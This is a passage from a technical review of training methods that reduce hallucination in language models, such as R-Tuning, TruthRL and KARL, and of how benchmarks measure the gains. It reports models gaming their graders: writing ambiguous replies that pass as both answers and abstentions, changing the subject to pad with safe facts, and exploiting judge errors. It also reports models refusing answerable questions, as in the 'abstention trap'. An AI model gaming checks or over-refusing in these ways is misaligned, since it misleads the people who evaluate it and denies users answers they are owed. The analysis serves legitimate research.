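Some human exams already work this way, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in each question's instructions, as these exams do. If the threshold is hidden, a model that rarely abstains wins under a light penalty and one that often abstains wins under a heavy penalty, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of penalty. When the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do well at every threshold.

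### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Ordinary fine-tuning can also destroy a model's ability to say that it does not know. *Don't Make It Up* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) links this loss to shifts in the model's activations during training.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early way to train the ability instead. The model first answers every question in the training set once. If its answer matches the reference, the question counts as certain, and otherwise as uncertain. The researchers then prepare the training examples in one of two ways:

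- **Adding a statement of confidence.** Every example keeps its reference answer. After it comes a question asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
- **Replacing the answer.** Certain questions keep their reference answers. Uncertain ones get one of 16 refusals, such as "It is not known".

Zhang and colleagues preferred the first version because it uses all the reference answers. But that version also trains the model to produce facts it got wrong, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. Later studies that refer to R-Tuning usually mean something like the second version. For example, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assigns "I don't know" to questions outside the model's knowledge.

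The second version reduces errors but also loses many right answers. Zhang and colleagues tested it with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on ParaRel, a set of short questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. The trained model answered 44% of the test questions and got 86% of those right, which means it answered 38% of all questions correctly and 6% incorrectly. After ordinary SFT, the same model answered every question, getting 64% right and 36% wrong. R-Tuning thus removed about five sixths of the errors and two fifths of the right answers. The 7B model answered fewer than 10% of the exam questions in MMLU.

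One reason may be that R-Tuning marks a question as uncertain after a single wrong attempt, even if the model would have got it right on the next, so the model learns to refuse questions it partly knows. Refusals may also have dominated the training data, since LLaMA-7B, before fine-tuning, answered only 38% of the ParaRel test questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the questions without reference answers. The model answered each question ten times, and they labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. In 8 of 12 comparisons, this version was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But the 50% cut-off is arbitrary, so a model that knew 90% of the answers would still learn to say "unsure" half the time.

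### Questions about things that do not exist

Refusals in the training data have to be paired with questions the model can't answer, and every model has to be tested separately to find those questions. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) avoids this testing by using questions about made-up terms, which no model can know.

They started with 909 invented terms and searched for each one on Google, Bing and Brave, and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. This left 676 that seemed not to exist. Llama-3.1-405B then wrote questions that combine an invented term with a real one, such as how nanorobotics could be used in medicine together with "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". Other questions contain only real terms, so that the model doesn't learn to deny everything.

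Three large models (Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) wrote the answers. Their instructions defined the real term and stated that the invented one was unknown. A good answer explains the real term and then says that the model has no information about the invented one. The researchers discarded answers that left out either term, did not acknowledge that the invented one was unknown, or denied that the real one exists. The resulting dataset, HypoTermInstruct, has 31,487 answers to 11,151 questions.

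To measure its effect, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 68,856 general instructions. They then repeated each run with 8,961 HypoTermInstruct examples, about 13% of the total, replacing some of the general ones. They tested 100 random combinations of training settings on the base and chat versions of both models, making 400 pairs of runs. The table shows the median change within pairs, in percentage points. The HypoTerm Score applies the same three checks to a model's answers about terms that were not in the training data.

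| Model | HypoTerm Score | FActScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, base | +25.0 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, chat | +25.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Gemma learned to recognise invented terms, while Llama barely improved. Both gained less than one point on biographies. Invented terms are easier because the model has seen nothing about them, whereas in a biography of a real singer it must judge which of many partly learned details to leave out.

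The method sometimes helped with this. In the pair of runs that differed most on FActScore, both Llama models wrongly described the singer Liam Payne as an actor. The model trained on general instructions then invented a film career, and only about 10% of its 49 claims were true. The model trained on HypoTermInstruct stopped after 12 claims, of which 83% were true. The small median gain suggests that such cases were rare.

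Unnecessary refusals rose only slightly. On questions containing only real terms, the models said they lacked information up to 1.8 points more often, but they ignored the terms less often, so the share of substantive answers rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points. The drop in safety was statistically significant only for the base models. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the models learned to be helpful whenever they were confident, even with harmful requests, because the training data contained no examples of refusing such requests.

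They also looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates real terms from invented ones. This direction was almost perpendicular to those for knowledge and safety, which they take as evidence that a model can learn to admit ignorance without losing either. The evidence is weak, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also almost perpendicular.

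### A reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can apply the penalty from Kalai's argument during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, reward a model with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They train with GRPO, which gives each answer in the group sampled for a question an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

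and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model trained on other CRAG questions and could read retrieved documents. This version of R-Tuning sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong.

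| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| SFT | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| GRPO, abstentions penalised like errors | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The model trained with TruthRL made less than half as many errors as the original model and gave more right answers. Penalising abstentions the same as errors produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the SFT model answered nearly all of them wrongly.

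Using new answers during training also seems to matter. The error rate was 43.7% after DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. When Wei and colleagues repeated DPO with new pairs each round, the rate fell to 29.5% in the third round and rose to 33.9% in the fourth.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold for answering. If an abstention earns a points, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of being right, exceeds (1 + a)/2, which is 25% for a = −0.5 and 75% for a = +0.5. Wei and colleagues tried both values. With −0.5, the model got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong, and with +0.5 it got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. Moving from 0 to +0.5 lowered the share of right answers by 6.1 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by only 3.6. This roughly matches the theory, since the higher threshold makes the model abstain on questions it would get right 50%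 to 75% of the time.

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the best truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This result is unsurprising because the score uses the same weights as the reward. If the score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would be slightly ahead, at 51.6 to 49.2.

### How abstention can take over

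A model trained in this way may stop answering altogether. Suppose it answers a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The rewards are six −1s and two 0s, so the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention has an advantage of

(0 − (−0.75)) / 0.433 = +1.73

and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore pushes strongly towards "I don't know".

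A smaller reward for abstaining would not weaken this push. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between rewards, so an abstention in this group would still have an advantage of +1.73 if it earned −0.9 instead of 0. The advantage is larger when abstentions are rarer, reaching +2.65 with seven wrong answers and one abstention.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, sampled eight answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training. Among the groups of answers that influence abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. Because "I don't know" fits any question, training a model to say it on hard questions can make it abstain on easy ones too. Once all eight answers to a question are abstentions, they earn equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. Gao and colleagues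 call this the abstention trap. When they trained Llama with TruthRL's reward on small batches of 64 questions, its abstention rate quickly reached 100%.

Wei and colleagues saw a similar result when they replaced the model that graded the answers with a simple rule. The trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got the rest wrong. A rule that compares wording rejects many correct answers phrased differently from the reference, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

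TruthRL worked well on CRAG with a model as the grader, so the trap is not inevitable. The original Llama already answered about half the CRAG questions correctly, so fewer groups would have contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

### Rewarding answers the model can sometimes find

KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one of the eight sampled answers is right, the question counts as solvable. The rewards are then:

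- **Solvable question:** +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention.
- **Unsolvable question:** +1 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues tried rewarding abstention on questions labeled unknown before training, which slightly lowered the model's truthfulness score. They suspected that the labels became outdated as the model learned. KARL retests which questions the model can answer each time it samples answers, so the labels change with the model.

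The table compares the advantages under three rewards for two groups of eight. The first has six wrong answers and two abstentions, and the second has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions.

| Reward | First group: abstention | Second group: right answer | Second group: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if right, otherwise 0 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| TruthRL | +1.73 | +2.12 | +0.71 |
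| KARL | +1.73 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Wei and colleagues say that any group with a right answer discourages abstention. The second group is an exception, because TruthRL's reward favours abstaining whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. KARL's reward discourages abstaining in the second group but does not address the first group, which causes the trap.

Gao and colleagues therefore divide training into two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use a simple reward of +1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, groups without a right answer have no effect on training, so the model can improve its answers before it is pushed harder to abstain. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward, and the model learns to abstain on those for which it still has no right answer.

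The training used 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and the test used other questions from the same set. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed without retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| SFT | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| GRPO, +1 if right, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
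| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% and raised right answers from 38.7% to 42.7%. Training with TruthRL's reward reduced both wrong and right answers. The two methods differed more on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which abstained on 83.0% of questions with TruthRL's reward and 49.5% with KARL.

Both parts of the first stage are necessary. Without the simple reward, Llama got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%. When all the questions in the first stage used the simple reward, the model completely stopped abstaining and did not resume in the second stage, because there were no abstentions left to reinforce. Skipping the second stage left 31.4% of answers wrong.

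The training questions also have to be hard enough. With a training set that the original model got about 90% right, KARL produced a model that abstained 0.5% of the time and was wrong 51.0% of the time. With a training set that the original model got about 10% right, the results were close to those in the table.

KARL's test of what a model knows is very generous, because a question counts as solvable if at least one of eight attempts is right. A model with only an 8.3% chance of being right on each attempt has an even chance of passing. By comparison, the rewards in Kalai's example favour answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would pass KARL's test 90% of the time. KARL's additional right answers therefore come partly from the model taking more risks.

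The model can also exploit the grader. Gao and colleagues found that when a single grading model labelled each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, the trained model wrote ambiguous replies that could pass as either a right answer or an abstention. They now identify abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", and send only the remaining replies to the grading model.

### Answering and adding "unsure"

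An and Xu reward a model for matching "sure" or "unsure" to the agreement among its sampled answers. They count "unsure" as an abstention, so the reward gives the model another way to abstain. Suppose six of ten answers name Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and the other four each name a different city, one of them New Haven. The model gets the confidence reward for answering "Hartford" with "sure" and "New Haven" with "unsure". Methods that measure uncertainty once per question would give all ten answers the same label, so the model would not learn which of them to trust.

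With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel, this reward raised the share of questions answered confidently and correctly from 48.8% to 59.4%, while R-Tuning lowered it to 40.5%. Some of the increase probably comes from the separate reward for correctness. The model trained with these rewards was worse than the R-Tuning model at abstaining on questions that the original model had got wrong, and it scored lower on An and Xu's combined measure (74.3 against 79.0). On questions from other datasets, it scored higher than the R-Tuning model on that measure.

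### What unnecessary refusals cost

An and Xu's combined measure shows how to account for refusals of questions that the model could have answered. They call a question known if the original model got it right. Suppose there are 50 known and 50 unknown questions, and that after training the model

- answers 30 known questions correctly and abstains on the other 20,
- abstains on 40 unknown questions and gets the other 10 wrong.

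The model gave 40 answers, of which 30 were right, so its precision in answering is 75%. It answered 30 of the 50 known questions, so its recall is 60%, and the harmonic mean of the two is 67%. For abstaining, the precision is 40 out of 60 and the recall is 40 out of 50, with a harmonic mean of 73%. The combined measure is the harmonic mean of these two results, about 70%. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0 on one of the two parts, so it cannot do well overall.

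This measure treats both kinds of mistake as about equally serious, which may not suit a particular use. Wrong answers matter more in a medical assistant than in a quiz app. If each right answer on Natural Questions earns 1 point and each wrong one loses w points, KARL scores 42.7 − 16.7w and TruthRL's reward scores 34.9 − 11.5w. When w is below about 0.5, the best choice is the model that never abstains, with 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong. KARL is best from there up to 1.5, and TruthRL's reward is best from 1.5 to about 3. Above that, a model that never answers is best because it scores 0 and the others score below 0.

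Compared with that model, KARL's rate of right answers was 13.6 points lower and its rate of wrong answers was 27.0 points lower, so it lost about one right answer for every two errors it avoided. Comparing KARL only with the untrained model hides this loss, because reinforcement learning also made the model better at finding answers.

Training a model to abstain fixes the confidence level below which it won't answer. With RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method, the model states its confidence in each answer, so a developer can choose the threshold after training and withhold answers that fall below it. A hospital could require 90% confidence and a quiz app 30%, using the same model. This only works if the stated confidence is accurate for the questions users ask. If users see every answer, they may still believe a wrong one marked as doubtful.

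## How much of the measured improvement is real?

A hallucination rate can fall without the model getting better at telling true from false. The model may make fewer claims, refuse more requests, or learn to write what an automatic judge accepts. It may also have been so weak before training that almost any training would have helped.

### Saying less

Precision favours short answers, because writing one correct fact is much easier than writing 50 without a mistake. In Newman's experiment, training on randomly chosen claims shortened the answers and produced about half of the gain in Mistral's biographies.

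In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason at length before answering open-ended factual questions, aiming to raise precision without losing detail. Reasoning models had done badly on such questions. Over six tests of long answers, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

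Llama 4 generated 7,000 training questions, modelled on real users' requests and on existing factual questions. For 3,000 of these, the Llama-3.1 model generated ten answers to each question, and the most precise one became an SFT example. VeriScore, an automatic checker, measured precision. Like FActScore, it splits an answer into claims, but it checks them with Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

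Chen and colleagues used the other questions for DPO, pairing a more precise answer with a less precise one. An answer with fewer false statements is usually shorter, so training on these pairs can teach the model to write less. They therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The trained model made slightly more supported claims than the original, but a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

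They then replaced DPO with GRPO, which scores new answers throughout training. The reward was

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, too slow for this kind of training, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

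The relevance term is there because a model can score well on precision and detail by changing the subject. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows averages over the six tests. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

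| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% by definition |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | not reported | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | not reported | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
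| GRPO, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision but the least popular answers, because the model padded them with true but general statements. Chen and colleagues chose the version that rewarded precision and relevance as their main model, which gave the detail term no weight. That model halved the number of unsupported claims and made 23% more supported ones, so shorter answers cannot explain its gain. DPO reached almost the same precision, so the two methods would have looked equal if only precision had been reported.

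Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, possibly because the formula divides by T + 1. An answer with no errors earns 0.5 if it makes one claim, 0.91 if it makes ten and 0.97 if it makes thirty, so very short answers already score lower.

The preference score does not reliably measure factual accuracy. GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, to those of Qwen2.5-32B 68.0% of the time, although QwQ-32B's precision was 13 points lower.

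None of the three terms measures how specific a claim is. The trained 8-billion-parameter model made nearly as many supported claims per answer as DeepSeek-V3 (29.0 against 30.7), which has 671 billion parameters and must store far more knowledge. On biographies, where the prompt sets the subject, DeepSeek-V3 made 24.0 supported claims and the trained model made 14.8. On broader questions, the smaller model may be stating safe, general facts.

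### Refusing more

FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, so a model can raise its score by refusing the hard requests. Suppose a model's biographies score 80 for 50 famous people and 20 for 50 obscure ones, for an average of 50. If the model learns to refuse every request about the obscure people, its average rises to 80, though none of its biographies has improved. Users see fewer false claims, but this benefits them only if the model refuses the requests it would have answered badly.

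Ackermann and Emanuilov tested this by reimplementing the version of R-Tuning that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know". They used Gemma-3-4B and questions about US rivers, such as their lengths and tributaries. Of the trained model's abstentions, 56.7% were appropriate, and it abstained on 63.7% of the questions that called for it. It answered 8.6% of all questions correctly, compared with 16.7% for the original model on a smaller set of questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that the model learned the wording of refusals rather than the limits of its knowledge, since 56.7% is barely better than chance.

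The setting makes this a poor test of R-Tuning:

- By their definition, an abstention is appropriate if their database of river facts does not support an answer. R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain when the model itself lacks the answer, so a model that sensibly declines to give a length it never learned would lose marks if the database contained it.
- Chance is 50% only if half of the questions call for abstention.
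- Gemma knew very little about rivers to begin with. Its 16.7% was below the 20% that the researchers give for guessing among five options.
- The copy of Gemma that they trained on the correct answers to the whole dataset did no better, on a test of almost the same size as that dataset. The training may simply not have worked.

The researchers also ran each experiment only once and were proposing a rival method that checks every claim against the database before the user sees it. The result is a reason to report which questions a model refuses, but it is weak evidence of how well R-Tuning works.

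The choice of test questions can also make a model seem better at abstaining than it is. In a side experiment in *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models abstained more readily on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen traces of a real but obscure work, which makes it more likely to guess. A test that uses only invented items would therefore overstate how well a model abstains in ordinary use.

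### Errors by automatic judges

Almost every result on long answers depends on an automatic judge, and few studies compare the judge's decisions with people's. Fan and colleagues made this comparison for HalluHard, their test of models in conversation. The test has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each followed by two more questions from another model. Except in coding, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. The judge checks that the source exists, then reads it in full, including PDFs, to see whether it supports the claim.

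The second check catches errors that are easy to miss. One model cited the SimpleQA paper, which is real, for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims in ten answers about research papers. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and how often three automatic judges agreed with their joint verdict. SAFE is an older judge that reads only the short snippets in search results.

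| Comparison | Whether the source is correct | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

Even the best judge was wrong about roughly one claim in eight when deciding whether a source supported it. HalluHard's judge beat SAFE by only about seven claims, so the sample is too small to rank the judges with confidence. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) got better results with leading models as judges. They reached an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that get flagged. But all the claims were about one person, the benchmark's author, Martin Monperrus. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how Vectara, a company that has ranked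 models by hallucination rate since 2023, found its detection model too limited and built a new judge that uses human-annotated examples.

Short answers are easier to grade. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grading model for three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on its overall index moved by less than a point, though that index also includes tests that did not change.

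Random mistakes by a judge tend to hide improvement, not create it. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a share e of claims, regardless of whether they are true, then

measured rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true rate

With e at 12%, a fall in the true rate from 40% to 20% would appear as a fall from 42% to 27%.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn to exploit them during training. If a checker accepts every vague sentence, a model trained on its verdicts will write vague sentences more often, and its scores from that checker will improve. Newman's study, F-DPO and the Gemma study each used one model both to label training data and to score the results.

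Chen and colleagues partly avoided this overlap by using different models in training and testing. In training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims, and a small Llama model judged relevance. The final tests used the original VeriScore with its own models, and GPT-4o judged relevance. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure and search the same way, so a weakness in the procedure would affect both. Nobody checked the answers by hand, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have adapted to the checker. The evidence is stronger for the biographies from Tian and colleagues' Llama-1 model trained with Wikipedia-based rankings, because people confirmed the gain.

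### Old models and weak baselines

Most of the experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and many of those models date from 2023 or 2024. A weak model makes many errors that are easy to remove. DPO improved BART, the 2020 summarisation model, by a large amount, but only to about the level where Llama-3.2-3B started, and Llama-3.2-3B then gained far less. Tian's gains were also smaller when training started from Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already fine-tuned.

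The choice of comparison can also inflate a gain. NOVA's lead over Nuggets was less than half its lead over training on all the data. None of FLAME's fine-tuned models matched the FActScore of the pretrained model with sample biographies in its prompt. A developer deciding whether to adopt a method needs to compare it with the best simple alternative, which is rarely an untrained model.

Switching to a newer or larger model is one such alternative. On HalluHard, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 71.8% without extended reasoning, and its successor GPT-5.2 had 58.8%. The smallest version of GPT-5 had 85.1%. Both gaps are about 13 points, as large as many gains from fine-tuning, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

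### What leading models show

Developers of leading models use methods of this kind. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a step called knowledge probing, which combines self-evaluation with synthetic data. Llama 3 writes a question about a passage from its pretraining data, answers it several times, and grades the answers against the passage. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes a training example. Meta stated that this stage of training should teach a model to know what it knows rather than add knowledge, citing the PaLM study by Gekhman and colleagues. The report does not include a measurement of how much this step reduced hallucinations.

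More recent announcements can leave even the measurement unclear. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed the figure to 2% within hours and had restored 4.2% by the next evening. The reported rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That variation is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card, the technical document published with the model, had "barely any details" about this test and did not give the number of questions.

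Independent tests give clearer evidence. The original AA-Omniscience, by Jackson and colleagues, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At its launch in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis), with a net score of 67. The 86 models tested at the update scored almost the same on public questions as on private ones, so there is little sign that developers trained on the public questions.

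Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than not. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate out of the questions not answered correctly, here 21%, which makes the model's rate about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

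Most of the past year's progress on this test seems to come from knowledge. Grok 4, which had the highest accuracy in November 2025, answered about 39% of questions correctly and 39% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 12% wrong, and would get about 13% wrong if it had Grok 4's hallucination rate of 64%. Almost all of the difference in errors therefore comes from Claude Fable 5.2 answering more questions correctly, which Artificial Analysis has linked to model size and the amount of pretraining. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies and the questions have changed. Still, much of the fine-tuning in the earlier studies aimed to change what a model does when it lacks an answer, and that behaviour accounts for very little of the difference here.

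A model that answers hardly any questions correctly can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5-1B a rate of 1%, which means it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right.

HalluHard gives much higher rates because it counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model invents a source for it or cites one that does not support it. The table shows February 2026 averages over the four subjects, and developers have since released newer models.

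| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 58.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76.8% | not reported |

On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share not supported by their source from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias. The gap between the two models may therefore reflect their choice of sources as much as any difference in honesty or training.

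HalluHard does not correct for the advantage of short answers either. Its judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims from each answer, which Fan and colleagues say keeps models comparable. But a random sample has the same expected error rate as the full answer, so a model that writes five safe claims still scores better than one that writes thirty riskier claims.

The same model can get very different scores depending on its settings. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no extended reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings. Between releases, a developer may also change the model's size, pretraining data, reasoning, search tools and several stages of fine-tuning at once, so a better score on either benchmark can't be credited to self-evaluation, contrastive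 supervision or data filtering. Isolating the effect of one method would require testing two copies of the same model at the same settings, one trained with the method and one without it.

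## Do the gains hold on questions unlike the training data?

Even a controlled comparison can mislead if the test questions come from the same dataset as the training questions, as they do in most of the experiments so far. Users ask about far more than any training set covers. Some researchers therefore test fine-tuned models on less familiar questions, and these tests differ in how far they move from the training data:

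- **New subjects.** A model that trained on questions about some topics answers similar questions about others.
- **A new domain.** A model that trained on biographies explains medical terms.
- **A new answer format.** A model that trained on open questions picks from multiple-choice options.
- **A new task.** A model that trained on finding names in a list summarises a meeting.

Here too, a better score may come only from shorter answers or more refusals. If a model has instead learned to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, a larger share of the answers it gives should be correct, and it should rarely refuse a question it could have answered.

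### New subjects

Ordinary DPO treats each answer as a whole. If the better of two answers has nine true sentences and one false one, DPO makes the false sentence more likely too. It also makes the true sentences in the worse answer less likely. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave both out of the loss. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its sentences' log-ratios, so they can drop the unwanted terms:

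loss = −log σ(β × (R(true sentences in the better answer) − R(false sentences in the worse answer)))

where R is the sum of the log-ratios over those sentences.

In one study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labelled each sentence of the sampled answers as true or hallucinated. On 177 questions about other topics, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with the masked loss. But ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and scored this test. When answers were scored with FActScore instead, the share of correct facts rose only from 19.4% to 23.4% with ordinary DPO and to 25.6% with the masked loss. The masked loss therefore led ordinary DPO by 2.2 percentage points under FActScore, compared with 9.1 under ANAH-v2.

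Gu and colleagues also asked whether a developer should collect more topics or more questions about each topic. The table gives the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labeled correct.

| Training questions | Topics | Questions per topic | Correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 894 | 3 | 65.0% |
| 2,682 | 2,682 | 1 | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 1,788 | 3 | 71.6% |
| 5,364 | 2,682 | 2 | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 2,682 | 3 | 77.5% |

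Covering more topics with the same number of questions added 4.0 points on the smaller set and 1.5 on the larger. Gu and colleagues also point out that each step up in topics added about 6 points, compared with about 4 for each step up in questions per topic. This second comparison is weaker evidence because both series end with the same model and the topic series starts lower.

The gains transfer best to topics that the model represents similarly to the training topics. Gu and colleagues used Llama's internal representations to divide the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them. Training on the near group gave 73.4% and training on the far group 68.9%, while two random groups gave 71.1% and 70.6%. When they measured distance with another model's representations, the gap between near and far shrank to less than a percentage point. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues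 found that learning new facts caused the most forgetting of old facts with similar representations.

Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed the model's knowledge, not only how often it produces a good answer. When they sampled 256 answers per question and kept the best, the untrained model reached 81.0% and the trained one 94.1%, so extra attempts did not close the gap. This evidence is suggestive at best, because ANAH-v2 both picked the best answers and scored them, and a model that had only learned to avoid risky sentences would also score higher.

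CASAL was trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, which also asks short factual questions. It clearly outperformed SFT and DPO there, but not clearly GRPO. CASAL had a hallucination rate of 11.7%, compared with 12.8% for GRPO, and refused 13.8% of known questions, compared with 17.3%. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error Yang and colleagues give for GRPO.

### A new domain

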